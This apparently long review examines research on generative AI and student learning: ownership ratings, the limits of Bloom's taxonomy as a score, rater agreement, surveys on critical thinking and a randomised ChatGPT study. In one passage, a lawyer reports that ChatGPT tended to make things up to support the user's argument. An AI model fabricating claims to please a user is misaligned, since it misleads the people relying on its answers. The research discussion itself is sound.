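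Researchers can also measure how much a user changes an AI draft. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) describes methods that translation researchers use for this, including edit distance, which counts the changes between a draft and its final version. An editor who spends ten minutes checking every claim and finds nothing wrong scores zero, the same as someone who never read the draft. Logs of the whole process would better distinguish these two people. *Authorship Drift* (2026) combines people's ratings of their authorship with records of how they used the AI's output, so that researchers can compare perceived with actual authorship.

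### Does ownership predict learning?

Joshi and Vogel's experiment on margin notes offers the most direct comparison of ownership and comprehension. In it, 32 people read six texts of about 500 words and made three notes on each, using a different method for each text. The methods ranged from writing the notes themselves to selecting passages for the AI to summarize. Two hours later, they answered six questions about each text without looking at it.

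| Median | Wrote notes alone | Wrote notes with AI feedback | AI summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership (0–100) | 100 | 97 | 24 |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 61 | 70.5 | 11.5 |
| Comprehension (0–6) | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Ownership and mental demand differed greatly across the six methods, but comprehension did not differ significantly (p = .054). The p-value is close enough to the usual threshold that the summaries may have harmed comprehension somewhat. High scores could have hidden a difference, although Joshi and Vogel also found none with harder texts and a 12-question test, or after a 24-hour delay. However, everyone had the full text in front of them and may have learned mostly from reading it. When the AI replaces the reading, lower ownership might go with a larger loss of comprehension.

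The EEG study gives another reason to doubt that ownership ratings show how involved a user was. Its search users claimed full ownership of their first essay less often than its ChatGPT users did, but they were far better at quoting from it.

Other studies find that ownership falls when AI does more of the work. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) found lower ownership of both essays and stories when ChatGPT was the main writer. Naz, Sardar and Nawaz (2026), in *Preserving Cognitive Ownership in Higher Education*, found that among 412 UK students, those who used AI to replace their own work tended to have weaker "cognitive ownership". If students who delegate more also learn less, ownership will be correlated with learning even if feeling ownership has no effect on learning.

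None of these experiments compares people who made the same contribution but felt different degrees of ownership, so none shows that ownership predicts recall or learning once actual contribution is held constant. Researchers could test this by logging which ideas and sentences each student supplied, asking about ownership as soon as she finished, and testing her without AI a week later. They could then compare two students who had each written the argument and left half the sentences to the AI, to see whether the one who felt more ownership could explain the essay better.

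## Can Bloom's taxonomy serve as an outcome scale?

The categories in Bloom's taxonomy are useful labels for test questions, but they don't form a scale that lets researchers add up scores for a person's thinking. Researchers often use them to describe differences in what students can do, such as whether a student who can quote her essay can also explain its argument or find its flaws. When AI helps with the work, the result can also earn a high label without the person having done the thinking.

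### From exam questions to a grid

The taxonomy began as a way to reduce examiners' work. Benjamin Bloom, who helped run examinations at the University of Chicago, wanted universities to share test questions, which required agreement on what each question tested. From 1949, Bloom and a group of measurement specialists met about twice a year to work out common categories. Their 1956 handbook listed six: Knowledge, Comprehension, Application, Analysis, Synthesis and Evaluation. Krathwohl, a member of the group, writes in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (2002) that they assumed students had to master each category before the next.

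Lorin Anderson and David Krathwohl published a revision in 2001. They turned the categories into verbs (remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create) and put create, the former Synthesis, at the top. They also separated what students do from what they do it with. In "remember the law of supply and demand", the verb gives the cognitive process and the noun gives the knowledge. The revision has four kinds of knowledge:

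- Factual knowledge covers terms and details.
- Conceptual knowledge covers how the details fit together.
- Procedural knowledge covers how to do something.
- Metacognitive knowledge is about thinking itself, including one's own.

Crossing six processes with four kinds of knowledge gives a grid of 24 cells. Teachers can place their objectives in the grid and see what they have left out. When people classified courses and exams with the original taxonomy, they almost always found a heavy emphasis on recall.

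Many researchers now use only the taxonomy's six cognitive processes and leave out its types of knowledge. This can make results harder to interpret, because the two dimensions tend to go together. *Probing Internal Assumptions of the Revised Bloom’s Taxonomy* classified 940 biology questions and found that factual knowledge mostly went with "remember" and procedural knowledge with "apply". If AI users did worse on "apply" questions, they might have had trouble with procedures in particular rather than with applying what they knew.

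Both versions classify what teachers want students to learn. Labelling test questions fits that purpose, and the original handbook, Bloom's *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives*, contains sample questions. Adding up the labels to score a person is a later use that the taxonomy was not designed for.

### Compound interest at six levels

One topic can produce questions at every level.

| Bloom level | Task | A good answer |
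|---|---|---|
| Remember | Write down the formula for yearly compound interest. | balance = P × (1 + r)^t, where P is the starting sum, r the yearly rate and t the number of years |
| Understand | Explain why savings grow by more each year. | Each year's interest also earns interest. |
| Apply | Find the balance after three years on $1,000 at 5 percent. | 1,000 × 1.05³ = $1,157.63 |
| Analyse | Decide which loan costs less: 12 percent a year, compounded monthly, or 12.5 percent, compounded yearly. | The first really costs 1.01¹² − 1 = 12.68 percent a year, so the second is cheaper. |
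| Evaluate | Judge an advertisement that says savings at 6 percent double in ten years. | The claim is false, because $1,000 grows to only $1,791. |
| Create | Design a repayment plan for someone with three debts and an irregular income. | Many plans could work, and the student has to defend hers. |

Some of these labels are debatable. The revised taxonomy lists "comparing" under understand, so the loan question counts as analyse only if the student has to discover that the compounding period matters. If her teacher has given her a formula for converting monthly rates to yearly ones, she is just applying it. Checking the advertisement could also belong under apply, since it may take only one calculation.

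### Three ways to get a score

The most direct method is to write test questions for each level and see which ones people can answer. Mittal and colleagues did this with questions that progressed from nutrition facts to meal planning. A good answer shows that a person could handle that question under those conditions, but not whether she reasoned it out or remembered it.

Other researchers ask people to rate themselves. *Blended knowledge sharing model in design professional* describes a questionnaire for design courses with three items per level, asking, for example, whether learners can justify a decision or create new products. Its Cronbach's alpha was 0.912, so people answered the items consistently. But they would also do that if they based every answer on one general impression of how well the course had gone. Self-ratings measure how capable people feel, which can be far from what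 they can do, as the Middlebury students' guesses about their test scores showed.

Researchers can also have a human coder or a computer program assign a Bloom level to a prompt, a whole conversation or a finished report. A prompt shows what the user asked for. A conversation may also show some of the user's own reasoning, but only what the user typed. A finished report combines the work of the user and the AI.

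### Two learners with the same total

Suppose a researcher codes four prompts from each of two learners and numbers Bloom's levels from 1 (remember) to 6 (create). Ana's prompts are all at apply (3), so her average is 3. Ben has two prompts at remember (1), one at analyse (4) and one at create (6), so his average is also 3. That average would place Ben at apply, although none of his prompts were at that level.

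The deeper problem is that the numbers assigned to the levels are arbitrary. The taxonomy ranks analyse above apply but doesn't specify by how much. Any set of rising numbers would preserve that order, but the choice of numbers can determine which group scores higher.

| Numbers for the six levels | Ana's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 | 12 | 20 |
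| 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 20 | 16 |

Many researchers avoid averages by reporting the share of "higher-order" work, but the result depends on which levels they count as higher-order. Most count only the top three, which gives Ana 0 of 4 and Ben 2 of 4. *Examining Bloom's Taxonomy in Multiple Choice Questions* (Stringer, Santen and colleagues, 2021) also counts apply, which gives Ana 4 of 4 and leaves Ben at 2. Reporting how many prompts fall at each level takes more space but avoids this problem.

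### Do the levels form a hierarchy?

Even as a ranking, Bloom's taxonomy is only useful if its levels are in the right order. Many people can use the compound interest formula without being able to explain why it works, which a strict hierarchy would rule out because it requires people to understand an idea before they can apply it.

Studies of student performance don't support a strict hierarchy either. If each level builds only on the one below, scores on knowledge questions should directly predict scores on comprehension questions but not on application questions. *Probing Internal Assumptions* cites a 1981 study by Hill and McGaw that found direct links between categories that aren't adjacent, such as comprehension and analysis. A 1973 study found that a single underlying factor predicted performance in all six categories, so separate scores for each level may partly measure the same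 general ability.

The 2001 revision relaxed the hierarchy. Krathwohl accepts that the categories overlap and that explaining something ("understand") can be more complex than carrying out a routine procedure ("apply"). He still expects the midpoints of the categories to run from simple to complex. This is reasonable for typical tasks, but a researcher usually has only a few questions per level, and they may not be typical.

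A more basic objection is that people don't think one level at a time. Times Higher Education's *The trouble with Bloom’s taxonomy in an age of AI* gives the example that explaining the textbook definition of life looks like a low-level task, but a student who discusses why every definition is incomplete shows considerable insight. The article suggests that a web of related skills may describe thinking better than a hierarchy of levels does.

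### How well do raters agree?

Researchers usually report agreement between raters as kappa, which removes the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Trained raters who work together often agree fairly well. In *Probing Internal Assumptions*, three coders reached 0.70 on the 159 questions that all of them classified. In *Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam*, two raters reached 0.67 when sorting statistics questions into only three levels.

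The highest of these figures comes from *The retention benefits of cumulative versus non-cumulative midterms in introductory biology*, where two raters agreed on the Bloom level of 88 percent of exam questions, with a kappa of 0.81. When they sorted the same questions into just two categories, lower-order and higher-order, kappa fell to 0.71 because they often disagreed about where "apply" questions belonged. They eventually decided that an apply question was higher-order if it took at least two steps of thinking.

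Such rules make a team more consistent, but another team may choose different ones. The biology coders in *Probing Internal Assumptions* found "understand" and "analyse" hard to tell apart, so they labelled a question "understand" if it involved a single relationship and "analyse" if students had to combine several. Two teams with different rules could each report a high kappa and still label the same question differently.

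Agreement is lower between people with different knowledge of the subject. Stringer and colleagues gave 137 first-year medical students 20 practice questions, half of which faculty had classified as higher-order. On average, the students' classifications matched the faculty's 70.2 percent of the time. Since guessing would produce 50 percent agreement, this corresponds to a kappa of about (0.702 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.40.

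Assigning a question to a Bloom level takes judgement, because the verb alone does not identify the level. In the biology questions, each of the five most common prompt words, including "describe" and "explain", appeared at five or more of the six levels. More than half of the questions had no action verb and used words such as "which" or "what". Many guides still tell teachers to write "describe" for a simple question and "judge" for a demanding one.

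### The same question at different levels

A question's level also depends on what the person answering it already knows. *Probing Internal Assumptions* gives the example of a question about interpreting a graph. If the instructor has handed out a study guide with the accepted interpretations, students only have to remember them. The coders couldn't take this into account because they saw the questions but not the lessons.

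Faculty had meant one question to require higher-order thinking, but 81 percent of the medical students called it lower-order and only 1.5 percent got it wrong. Stringer and colleagues think the students recognised a familiar pattern. Across all the questions, students who answered incorrectly had about three times the odds of calling a question higher-order, even after the researchers accounted for confidence. Less confident students were also more likely to call a question higher-order.

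Stringer and colleagues conclude that unsure students were reasoning about questions that others could answer from memory. This is plausible, but nobody observed how the students reached their answers, and they may have used "higher-order" to mean "hard".

The thinking a test question requires depends on what the student has already seen, which is a serious problem for experiments with AI. Suppose one group studies compound interest with a chatbot that explains why monthly compounding makes a loan more expensive, while another group reads a textbook that doesn't. A later test question about why this happens would require analysis from the textbook group but only memory from the chatbot group. If the chatbot group did better, the researcher might report a gain in analysis when the students had only remembered an explanation. Researchers can reduce this risk by checking what each group saw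 and writing questions that neither group has encountered in any form.

### Level and difficulty

Higher-level questions are not always harder, though people often assume they are. A student may find it harder to remember an obscure date than to judge a plainly false advertisement. *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* reports average scores from two medical school exams, neither of which had any questions above the apply level.

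| Average score | Closed-book exam, 2019 | Open-book exam, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | 73.0% (82 questions) | 88.7% (79 questions) |
| Understand | 70.1% (42 questions) | 84.8% (43 questions) |
| Apply | 73.8% (4 questions) | 81.3% (6 questions) |

In the closed-book exam, students did about equally well at all three levels. In the open-book exam, scores fell as the level rose, perhaps because students could look up facts more easily than ways to use them. There were too few "apply" questions in either year to say much about that level. But the pattern suggests that access to information can change the relative difficulty of the levels, and AI could do the same. A researcher who wants to know whether AI harms analysis in particular therefore needs questions of similar difficulty at each level. Otherwise the AI group may seem to have a problem with analysis when it only does worse on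 hard questions.

### Can software assign the levels?

Coding thousands of prompts by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Kumar, Gulwani and Singh (2025), in *Automated Analysis of Learning Outcomes and Exam Questions Based on Bloom's Taxonomy*, tested several methods on 600 labelled sentences. The most accurate was a support vector machine, a fairly simple program that learns to sort examples into categories. It reached 94 percent accuracy when trained with extra sentences made by replacing some words with synonyms. Without them it reached 75 percent, a surprisingly large difference for about 10 percent more data. The best general-purpose language models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached 72 to 73 percent with no examples to learn from.

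A program can score well on questions from a familiar source and badly on others. Faraji, Molavi and colleagues (2026) trained programs on one collection of questions and tested them on four others, using 4,179 questions in all, in *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification*. They report F1 scores, which reflect both wrong and missed labels and have a maximum of 1.

| Method | Same collection | Other collections |
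|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.68–0.82 | 0.40–0.70 |
| BERT, an older language model trained on the labels | 0.76–0.91 | 0.31–0.76 |

On average, the scores fell by 0.25 for the support vector machine and 0.28 for BERT. The programs had apparently learned how one group of teachers wrote and labelled questions. GPT-5, which received no special training, was steadier, scoring 0.71 to 0.76 with no examples and 0.76 to 0.84 when the prompt included selected examples and typical verbs from the same collection.

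The higher range may be slightly inflated. Faraji and colleagues report that the models classified all the questions in each collection, so GPT-5 may have been scored partly on examples it had already seen with their labels. Newer models may do better, but disagreement among experts limits how well any model can score. If two experts label a question differently, a model that agrees with one will disagree with the other.

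These figures are all for exam questions and learning objectives. Chatbot prompts are messier and often depend on earlier messages. Researchers who use a model to classify prompts should have people classify a sample of the same prompts and report the agreement between the two for each level. Overall agreement can be high even when "understand" and "analyse" are frequently confused.

### Creating without a creator

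When students can use a chatbot, the Bloom level of their work is weak evidence of how they thought. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a plan to repay three debts and hands in the result. A rater using Bloom's taxonomy would label the plan "create", because it combines debts, rates and income into something new, but the student may only have copied out three balances and typed a request. Before chatbots, a teacher could usually assume that the student who handed in a plan had designed it, though some students copied or had help.

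Coding the prompts doesn't fully solve this. A student who types "Compare these two loans and tell me which is cheaper" is asking for analysis but may do none herself. Another student notices that the loans compound at different intervals, works out how to make their rates comparable and asks only for 1.01 to the power of 12. Her prompt looks like a request for simple arithmetic, though she has done the analysis.

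Ayodele, Obayiuwana and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems*, use "fluent incompetence" to mean the ability to produce sophisticated work without understanding it. They warn that it can fool students as well as teachers. *Pedagogical Discernment in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends assessing how students work as well as what they hand in, for example through drafts, oral explanations and tasks in class. Drafts are weaker evidence than the other two because a chatbot can write them too. If a student has used AI to write a plan for a borrower, a teacher could instead tell her that the borrower's income has dropped by a third and ask her to revise the plan without AI.

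### Keep the taxonomy or revise it?

The best reason to keep the taxonomy is that teachers in different subjects already know it. *Human and AI collaboration in the higher education environment* points out that the taxonomy's shared vocabulary has allowed people to compare courses across institutions and disciplines. The taxonomy also discourages researchers from testing only recall and then making claims about thinking in general. These benefits don't require exact distances between levels or even a strict order.

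Several researchers have nevertheless proposed revisions for work with AI. Some replace the levels with things AI can do, such as "collect" and "adapt". These revisions may help teachers choose tools, but they don't describe what students learn. Jain and Samuel (2025) add categories for what users do, including "ventriloquising", or passively repeating what the AI produced. Asbari (2025) adds a "Zero Order Thinking State" below "remember" to describe passive use.

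Ayodele and colleagues make the most detailed proposal. They split each level of Bloom's taxonomy into what a person does alone and what she contributes when AI does part of the work.

| Bloom level | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Retrieve facts | Select and check the facts that AI supplies |
| Understand | Explain | Tell a sound explanation from one that only sounds right |
| Apply | Carry out a procedure | Specify the procedure and verify the result |
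| Analyse | Break a problem down | Frame the question and add context the AI lacks |
| Evaluate | Judge against criteria | Ask whether the criteria are the right ones |
| Create | Generate something new | Define the problem, the constraints and what would count as success |

A seventh level, "orchestration", covers deciding when to use AI, how far to trust it and whether one's own skills are fading. Ayodele and colleagues argue that people generally need the ability in the middle column before they can do the work in the last column well. They make an exception for AI help that teachers design to build that ability and gradually withdraw, provided that students can eventually manage alone. They also suggest ways to test readiness, such as planting three to five errors in an AI summary and asking students to find most of them without looking anything up.

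The model in *Pedagogical Discernment* also has independent and AI-assisted tasks at every level, but it is meant mainly to help teachers decide when to allow AI. In creative work, students come up with their first ideas without AI and may then use it for revision. Nobody has yet tested the model in practice.

Ayodele and colleagues compared their framework with the 2001 taxonomy and eight other proposals, scoring each on seven criteria. The 2001 taxonomy came first with 24 points out of 28, and theirs came second with 22. The older taxonomy led because it scored 4 for evidence of usefulness, while theirs scored 1. Without that criterion, theirs would lead by 21 to 20. However, they chose the criteria and scored their own work. Long use also doesn't show that the older taxonomy measures thinking accurately.

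Separating unaided from shared work would make studies of AI easier to interpret, but researchers can do that without a new taxonomy. The new one would require raters to distinguish 13 categories consistently (two versions of each of the six levels, plus orchestration), and they already have trouble with six. Orchestration may be the hardest to assess, because Ayodele and colleagues propose to grade it from students' written reflections on how they used AI, and a chatbot could write those too.

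## Do AI users report or show less higher-order thinking?

People who use AI at work mostly report putting less effort into analysing, combining and judging ideas. Researchers know much less about whether they think less well as a result. Two surveys link heavy AI use with weaker critical thinking and a third links handing work to AI with deeper learning, but none can show that AI was the cause. In a randomised experiment that scored each level of Bloom's taxonomy separately, students who had studied with ChatGPT did well on the lower levels but no better than other students on the highest.

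### Less effort at every level

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each person described three real tasks, such as writing a leaflet for diabetic patients, and the researchers kept 936 of these examples. For each task, participants rated how much effort the six kinds of thinking in Bloom's original taxonomy had taken compared with working without AI. They could skip any that didn't apply.

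| Kind of thinking | Less effort with AI | About the same | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Comprehension | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Application | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Analysis | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Synthesis | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Evaluation | 55% | 29% | 16% |

These are percentages of examples, not of people. Evaluation was the activity on which participants least often saved effort and most often spent more. Their comments suggest why. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws said it tended to make things up to support the user's argument, so checking its answers took time. A programmer found that fitting generated code into existing code took more effort than writing it from scratch. Lee and colleagues conclude that AI moves people's effort from gathering information to verifying it, and from carrying out a task to overseeing it.

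Participants who reported less effort may have thought just as much with the AI's support, or they may have left the thinking to the AI. Lee and colleagues also noticed that some people confused an easier task with easier critical thinking, especially when they liked the AI's answer. The question asked for a comparison with working without AI, so participants had to remember or imagine how hard the task would have been without it.

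The researchers also asked whether participants had done any critical thinking during each task, and participants said yes for 59 percent of the examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, on a five-point scale, was associated with half the odds of a yes. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do it was associated with odds 1.3 times as high, and confidence in judging the AI's output had a similar association. For someone with a 60 percent chance of reporting critical thinking, one more point of confidence in the AI would correspond to a 43 percent chance, and one more point of self-confidence to a 66 percent chance.

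People may trust AI most on tasks that need little thought, so a link between trust and less critical thinking wouldn't by itself show that trust stops people from thinking. One participant who wanted a passage to sound more professional knew ChatGPT could do it and never considered critical thinking relevant. In their written answers, 55 of the 319 participants said they hadn't thought critically because a task was trivial, while 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI. Another 58 described trouble inspecting the AI's answers, for example because they didn't know the subject well enough.

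The sample also limits what the survey can show. Nearly three-quarters of participants were under 35, and all used AI regularly, so the survey left out people who had tried AI and gone back to working without it. Before answering, participants saw examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email. The examples helped them understand the question but may also have led them to count routine checks as critical thinking.

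### What students say they learned

In *AI Literacy and Self-Perceived Cognitive Learning Outcomes Among University Students* (2026), 212 students in courses that include AI rated how much they had learned at each of the six levels of the revised Bloom's taxonomy. Students with higher AI literacy gave higher ratings at every level. After the researchers accounted for AI literacy and instructor feedback, neither weekly hours of AI use nor the share of AI use in class predicted the ratings.

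This is a good reason not to treat hours of use as a measure of how people use AI. But the questionnaire offers weak evidence about particular levels of thinking, because the students' answers didn't clearly separate some of the things it was meant to measure.

*Implications of AI-assisted Assignments for Cognitive Engagement and Emerging Ethical Themes* (Cempellin, Serfling and colleagues, 2026) reports a small pilot survey in humanities, design and STEM courses. Students rated AI's support for their thinking above three on average at all six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which the researchers describe as generally positive. They caution that the sample was too small to generalise from.

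Both surveys covered only students whose courses used AI, so neither can show whether the same students would have learned more without it. Students are also poor judges of this, as the note-taking experiment showed.

### Do frequent users think less critically?

*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) combined surveys and interviews with 666 people. Those who used AI tools more often tended to have lower critical thinking scores, and cognitive offloading statistically accounted for the link. Younger participants depended more on AI and had lower scores than older ones. People with more education had higher scores regardless of how much they used AI.

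The journal corrected the article in September 2025 because it had printed one table twice and left out the results for "deep thinking activities". Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) supplies the missing table and states that the conclusions are unaffected. The duplication doesn't cast doubt on the analysis, but one result in the new table is surprising. Education level accounts for about 86 percent of the variation in deep thinking activities in one analysis, while occupation accounts for about 3 percent in another. Survey answers rarely follow anything as closely as this figure suggests, and the correction doesn't discuss it. If the figure is right, education leaves little variation in this measure for AI use to explain.

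For *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities in spring 2025. They chose to define critical thinking as openness to other views combined with scepticism about claims, rather than use Bloom's taxonomy. They also asked about students' reflection (how far they monitor and question their own understanding) and their need to understand why things work.

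Among students, an increase of one standard deviation in routine AI use was associated with a drop of 0.66 standard deviations in self-reported reflection, 0.41 in critical thinking and 0.21 in the need for understanding. Students who liked technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers seemed more prone to this pattern, and previous experience with AI didn't protect them. Because the scores are self-reported, a student who has become more critical of her own thinking might rate herself lower.

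### Can handing over more work deepen learning?

By contrast, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Pedagogical Partnerships with Generative AI in Higher Education*, found that students who delegated more to AI reported deeper learning. Their study included 912 students in China, Europe and the United States. The learning specialist Hardman reports in *The "Cognitive Offloading" Paradox* that Wang and Zhang had expected the opposite.

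According to Hardman, students answered three questionnaires, two weeks apart. The first asked whether they treated AI as a partner. The second asked how critically they checked its output, which Wang and Zhang call vigilance, and how much work they handed over to it, or offloading. The third asked about "transformative learning", such as questioning long-held assumptions or seeing a subject differently. Students who saw AI as a partner reported more vigilance and more offloading. Students who reported more of either also reported more transformative learning, and the relationship was stronger for vigilance (0.437) than for offloading (0.333).

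Wang and Zhang then looked for a curve in the data and found a U shape, with reported learning falling and then rising as offloading increases. Hardman divides the curve into three zones: students who offload nothing learn slowly, those who use AI for scattered small jobs do worst, and those who hand over whole categories of work do best. Hardman places most current use of AI for learning in the middle zone.

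The published coefficients give a reason to doubt that last claim. Suppose offloading, x, is measured in standard deviations from the average, and the two reported coefficients belong to the same equation:

learning = 0.333x + 0.102x²

This curve reaches its lowest point at x = −1.63, where its slope, 0.333 + 0.204x, is zero. If offloading scores follow a bell curve, only about 5 percent of students offload less than that. For the rest, including most who offload less than average, more offloading goes with more reported learning. The coefficients may come from separate models, so the lowest point could be somewhere else. Either way, a U-shaped curve alone doesn't show that most students are near its lowest point.

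Wang and Zhang also fitted the curve after collecting their data, so other researchers should test it on a new sample. Because students reported every measure themselves, general enthusiasm could explain much of the pattern. A student who agrees strongly with most statements would score high on partnership with AI, careful checking, delegation and transformed learning.

These results don't necessarily contradict the other two surveys. Students who use AI often may be pasting in assignments or having it sort references while they work on the argument. *Generative AI, Cognitive Offloading, and Learner Agency in Higher Education*, a review of earlier research, makes a similar distinction between strategic offloading, which can free people to think about harder questions, and relying on AI without checking or reflecting. A survey that measures only how often people use AI would group both kinds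 of user together.

### Why the surveys can't show cause

Gerlich and Choudhuri and colleagues both used mediation models, which divide a relationship into steps. In the student survey, for example, trust in AI was linked to more AI use (0.64), which was linked to less reflection (−0.66). Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect of trust on reflection:

0.64 × (−0.66) = −0.42

The model predicts that a student whose trust is one standard deviation higher will score 0.42 standard deviations lower on reflection because she uses AI more. But in a simple chain like this, the correlations and their product would be the same if causation ran the other way. Students who dislike reflecting may turn to AI more often, and then come to trust it because they use it so much. The data can't show which explanation is right.

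A third factor could also produce the whole pattern. A student with two jobs and five courses may both use AI to save time and have little time to reflect. Researchers can adjust for workload if they measure it, but they can't adjust for every such factor.

Both surveys were cross-sectional. People answered all the questions at about the same time, so their answers give no direct evidence of what changed first. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they report associations rather than causes, but elsewhere in their paper they write about the "effects" of AI use.

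Wang and Zhang's two-week gaps help a little, because they asked about offloading before they asked about learning. But according to Hardman, they measured learning only at the end. A student who already questioned her assumptions before the study would look the same as one who started because of AI. To measure change, researchers would need to ask about learning at the beginning as well. Ideally, they would also assign AI use at random so they could attribute the change to it.

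### What students ask AI to do

Chat records don't rely on people remembering what they did. In a 2025 report on university students, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used AI to sort more than half a million conversations by Bloom level. About 40 percent involved creating, about 30 percent analysing, and fewer than 2 percent remembering.

The labels describe the work students asked Claude to do, not the students' own thinking, so the percentages don't show how much higher-order thinking students did. Anthropic acknowledged that students might be doing some of the thinking themselves, but was concerned that they could be outsourcing it. The same percentages could come from students doing ambitious projects or from students who had stopped writing their own essays.

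Records of the whole writing process come closer to showing what students do themselves. Ler's *The Cognitive Debt Problem* describes research that logged students' steps as they wrote. Students returned to their sources, planned, evaluated their own work and revised it when they wrote without AI, but tended to write, ask the AI, accept its answer and ask again when they used it. Evaluating one's own draft is higher-order thinking, so losing it would matter. But Ler doesn't name the study, which makes the claim hard to check. Logs can also miss evaluation that leaves no trace, such as a careful decision to keep the AI's text unchanged.

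### Tracing a 22-point gain

Ler also reports a randomised study in which students using AI beat a control group by 22 points on recall and comprehension. Three weeks later, the gap had shrunk to 6 points. Ler doesn't name this study either, but the figures match those in Akgun and Toker's *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025).

Akgun and Toker randomly assigned information systems students to study data privacy with ChatGPT, Google, an electronic textbook or no materials. The students went through three rounds, each with a 50-minute lecture, a 100-minute lab session and a quiz. In the first round, they answered questions about the EU's data protection law. In the second, they advised a company on collecting data about visitors to its website. In the third, they judged a privacy notice against the law and suggested improvements. They could use their assigned materials in the lab but not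 during the quizzes. Three weeks after the last task, they took another test.

| Average score without tools | No materials | Textbook | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember and understand: first quiz | 60.2 | 66.0 | 79.1 | 82.6 |
| Three weeks later | 59.3 | 67.6 | 67.8 | 65.5 |
| Apply: second quiz | 47.7 | 60.8 | 66.6 | 67.9 |
| Three weeks later | 45.9 | 61.3 | 63.1 | 64.5 |
| Analyse, evaluate and create: third quiz | 46.0 | 42.7 | 41.5 | 41.2 |
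| Three weeks later | 44.2 | 41.9 | 40.6 | 39.9 |

The 22-point gain is the difference between students with ChatGPT and students who had nothing to consult in the lab. ChatGPT's lead over Google was only 3.5 points and had disappeared three weeks later. The 22-point gain therefore reflects the value of having something to study from more than the value of AI.

In the table, students who studied with ChatGPT outscored the control group, which had only the lecture, by 20 points on the application quiz and by nearly 19 points three weeks later. They were therefore better at applying what they had learned, and the advantage seems to have lasted. Ler also writes that the control group did better on application at every point, which contradicts the table.

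At the highest levels, the group without materials had the best average, 4.8 points above the ChatGPT group, but the differences between groups were not significant. Given how much scores varied within the groups, the data are consistent with ChatGPT users doing anywhere from about 12 points worse to about 2 points better than the group without materials. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that ChatGPT harms higher-order thinking, but it can't rule out substantial harm.

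Several features of the study make the third quiz hard to interpret:

- It included questions on recall and comprehension as well as higher-order questions, so the score isn't a pure measure of analysing, evaluating and creating.
- All groups scored low, and a quiz that is too hard for everyone can hide real differences.
- Everyone did the three tasks in the same order, so fatigue or something learned in an earlier round could have affected the last one.
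- The final analysis covered 123 of the 152 students who had agreed to take part. Most of the others hadn't finished all the tasks, and if some groups lost more of their weaker students, the comparison would no longer be fair.

### What do meta-analyses add?

Meta-analyses could give a more precise answer, but the existing ones don't isolate higher-order thinking well. Readers may still come across the effect of g = 0.46 on higher-order thinking that Wang and Fan reported in a paper that has been retracted. Deng and colleagues also found a positive effect, but on higher-order thinking "propensities". A student can have a propensity to question evidence and still overlook a bad argument.

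*A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students Across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined 188 results from 133 studies with control groups and found that large language models had a positive but uneven overall effect on students. But it grouped critical thinking, creativity and problem solving with ordinary academic tests, so the average for that category could rise because students remembered more facts, even if their reasoning stayed the same.

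The variation in true effects between studies, which researchers call heterogeneity, matters as much as the average. Suppose AI improves higher-order thinking by 0.46 standard deviations on average, and the true effect varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the effects follow a bell curve, AI would make higher-order thinking worse in about one setting in eight. Huang and colleagues found larger gains in knowledge and skills when the AI acted as a tutor over a longer period, so a teacher who gives students a chatbot for one afternoon shouldn't expect the average effect.

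It's also often unclear whether students could use AI during the final test. Huang and colleagues excluded studies in which the control group used a language model or learned by a different method, but their listed criteria don't require the AI group to take the test without AI. The same problem affected some of the comparisons behind Deng and colleagues' estimate for academic performance.

Measured effects can be considerably larger when students have AI than when they work alone. Hardman cites a 2026 analysis by Xu and colleagues of 35 studies, which found an effect of g = 0.751 when students had AI and 0.369 when they worked independently. Neither figure is specific to higher-order thinking. Ler reports that a Stanford review of 20 causal studies in schools found that gains shrank or disappeared once students worked alone.

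## How should load, ownership and retention be read together?

Mental load, ownership and memory can each fall for several reasons, and measuring all three in the same people rules out only some of them. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, measured all three in 59 computing students at an Australian university who were taking or had just finished their first programming course.

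The students had 30 minutes to write three functions in C, each harder than the last. The researchers assigned 31 students to work with ChatGPT-4.5 and 28 to Google with its AI features switched off. Sensors recorded the students' pupil size and heart rate, and after each task the students rated their mental effort and the task's difficulty from 1 to 9. They then said how much of the code was their own and answered ten open questions without looking at it. Some questions covered general programming concepts and others covered details of the student's own solutions. They answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

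The results below are for the 55 students kept in the analysis. Effect sizes are Hedges' g, and a negative number means the ChatGPT group scored lower.

| Average | Google (26 students) | ChatGPT (29 students) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code score | 69% | 89% | 1.24 |
| Recall straight afterwards | 53% | 41% | −0.71 |
| Recall after 48 hours | 52% | 39% | −0.77 |
| Share of the code claimed as their own | 81% | 45% | −1.05 |
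| Psychological ownership (1–5) | 4.30 | 2.92 | −1.11 |

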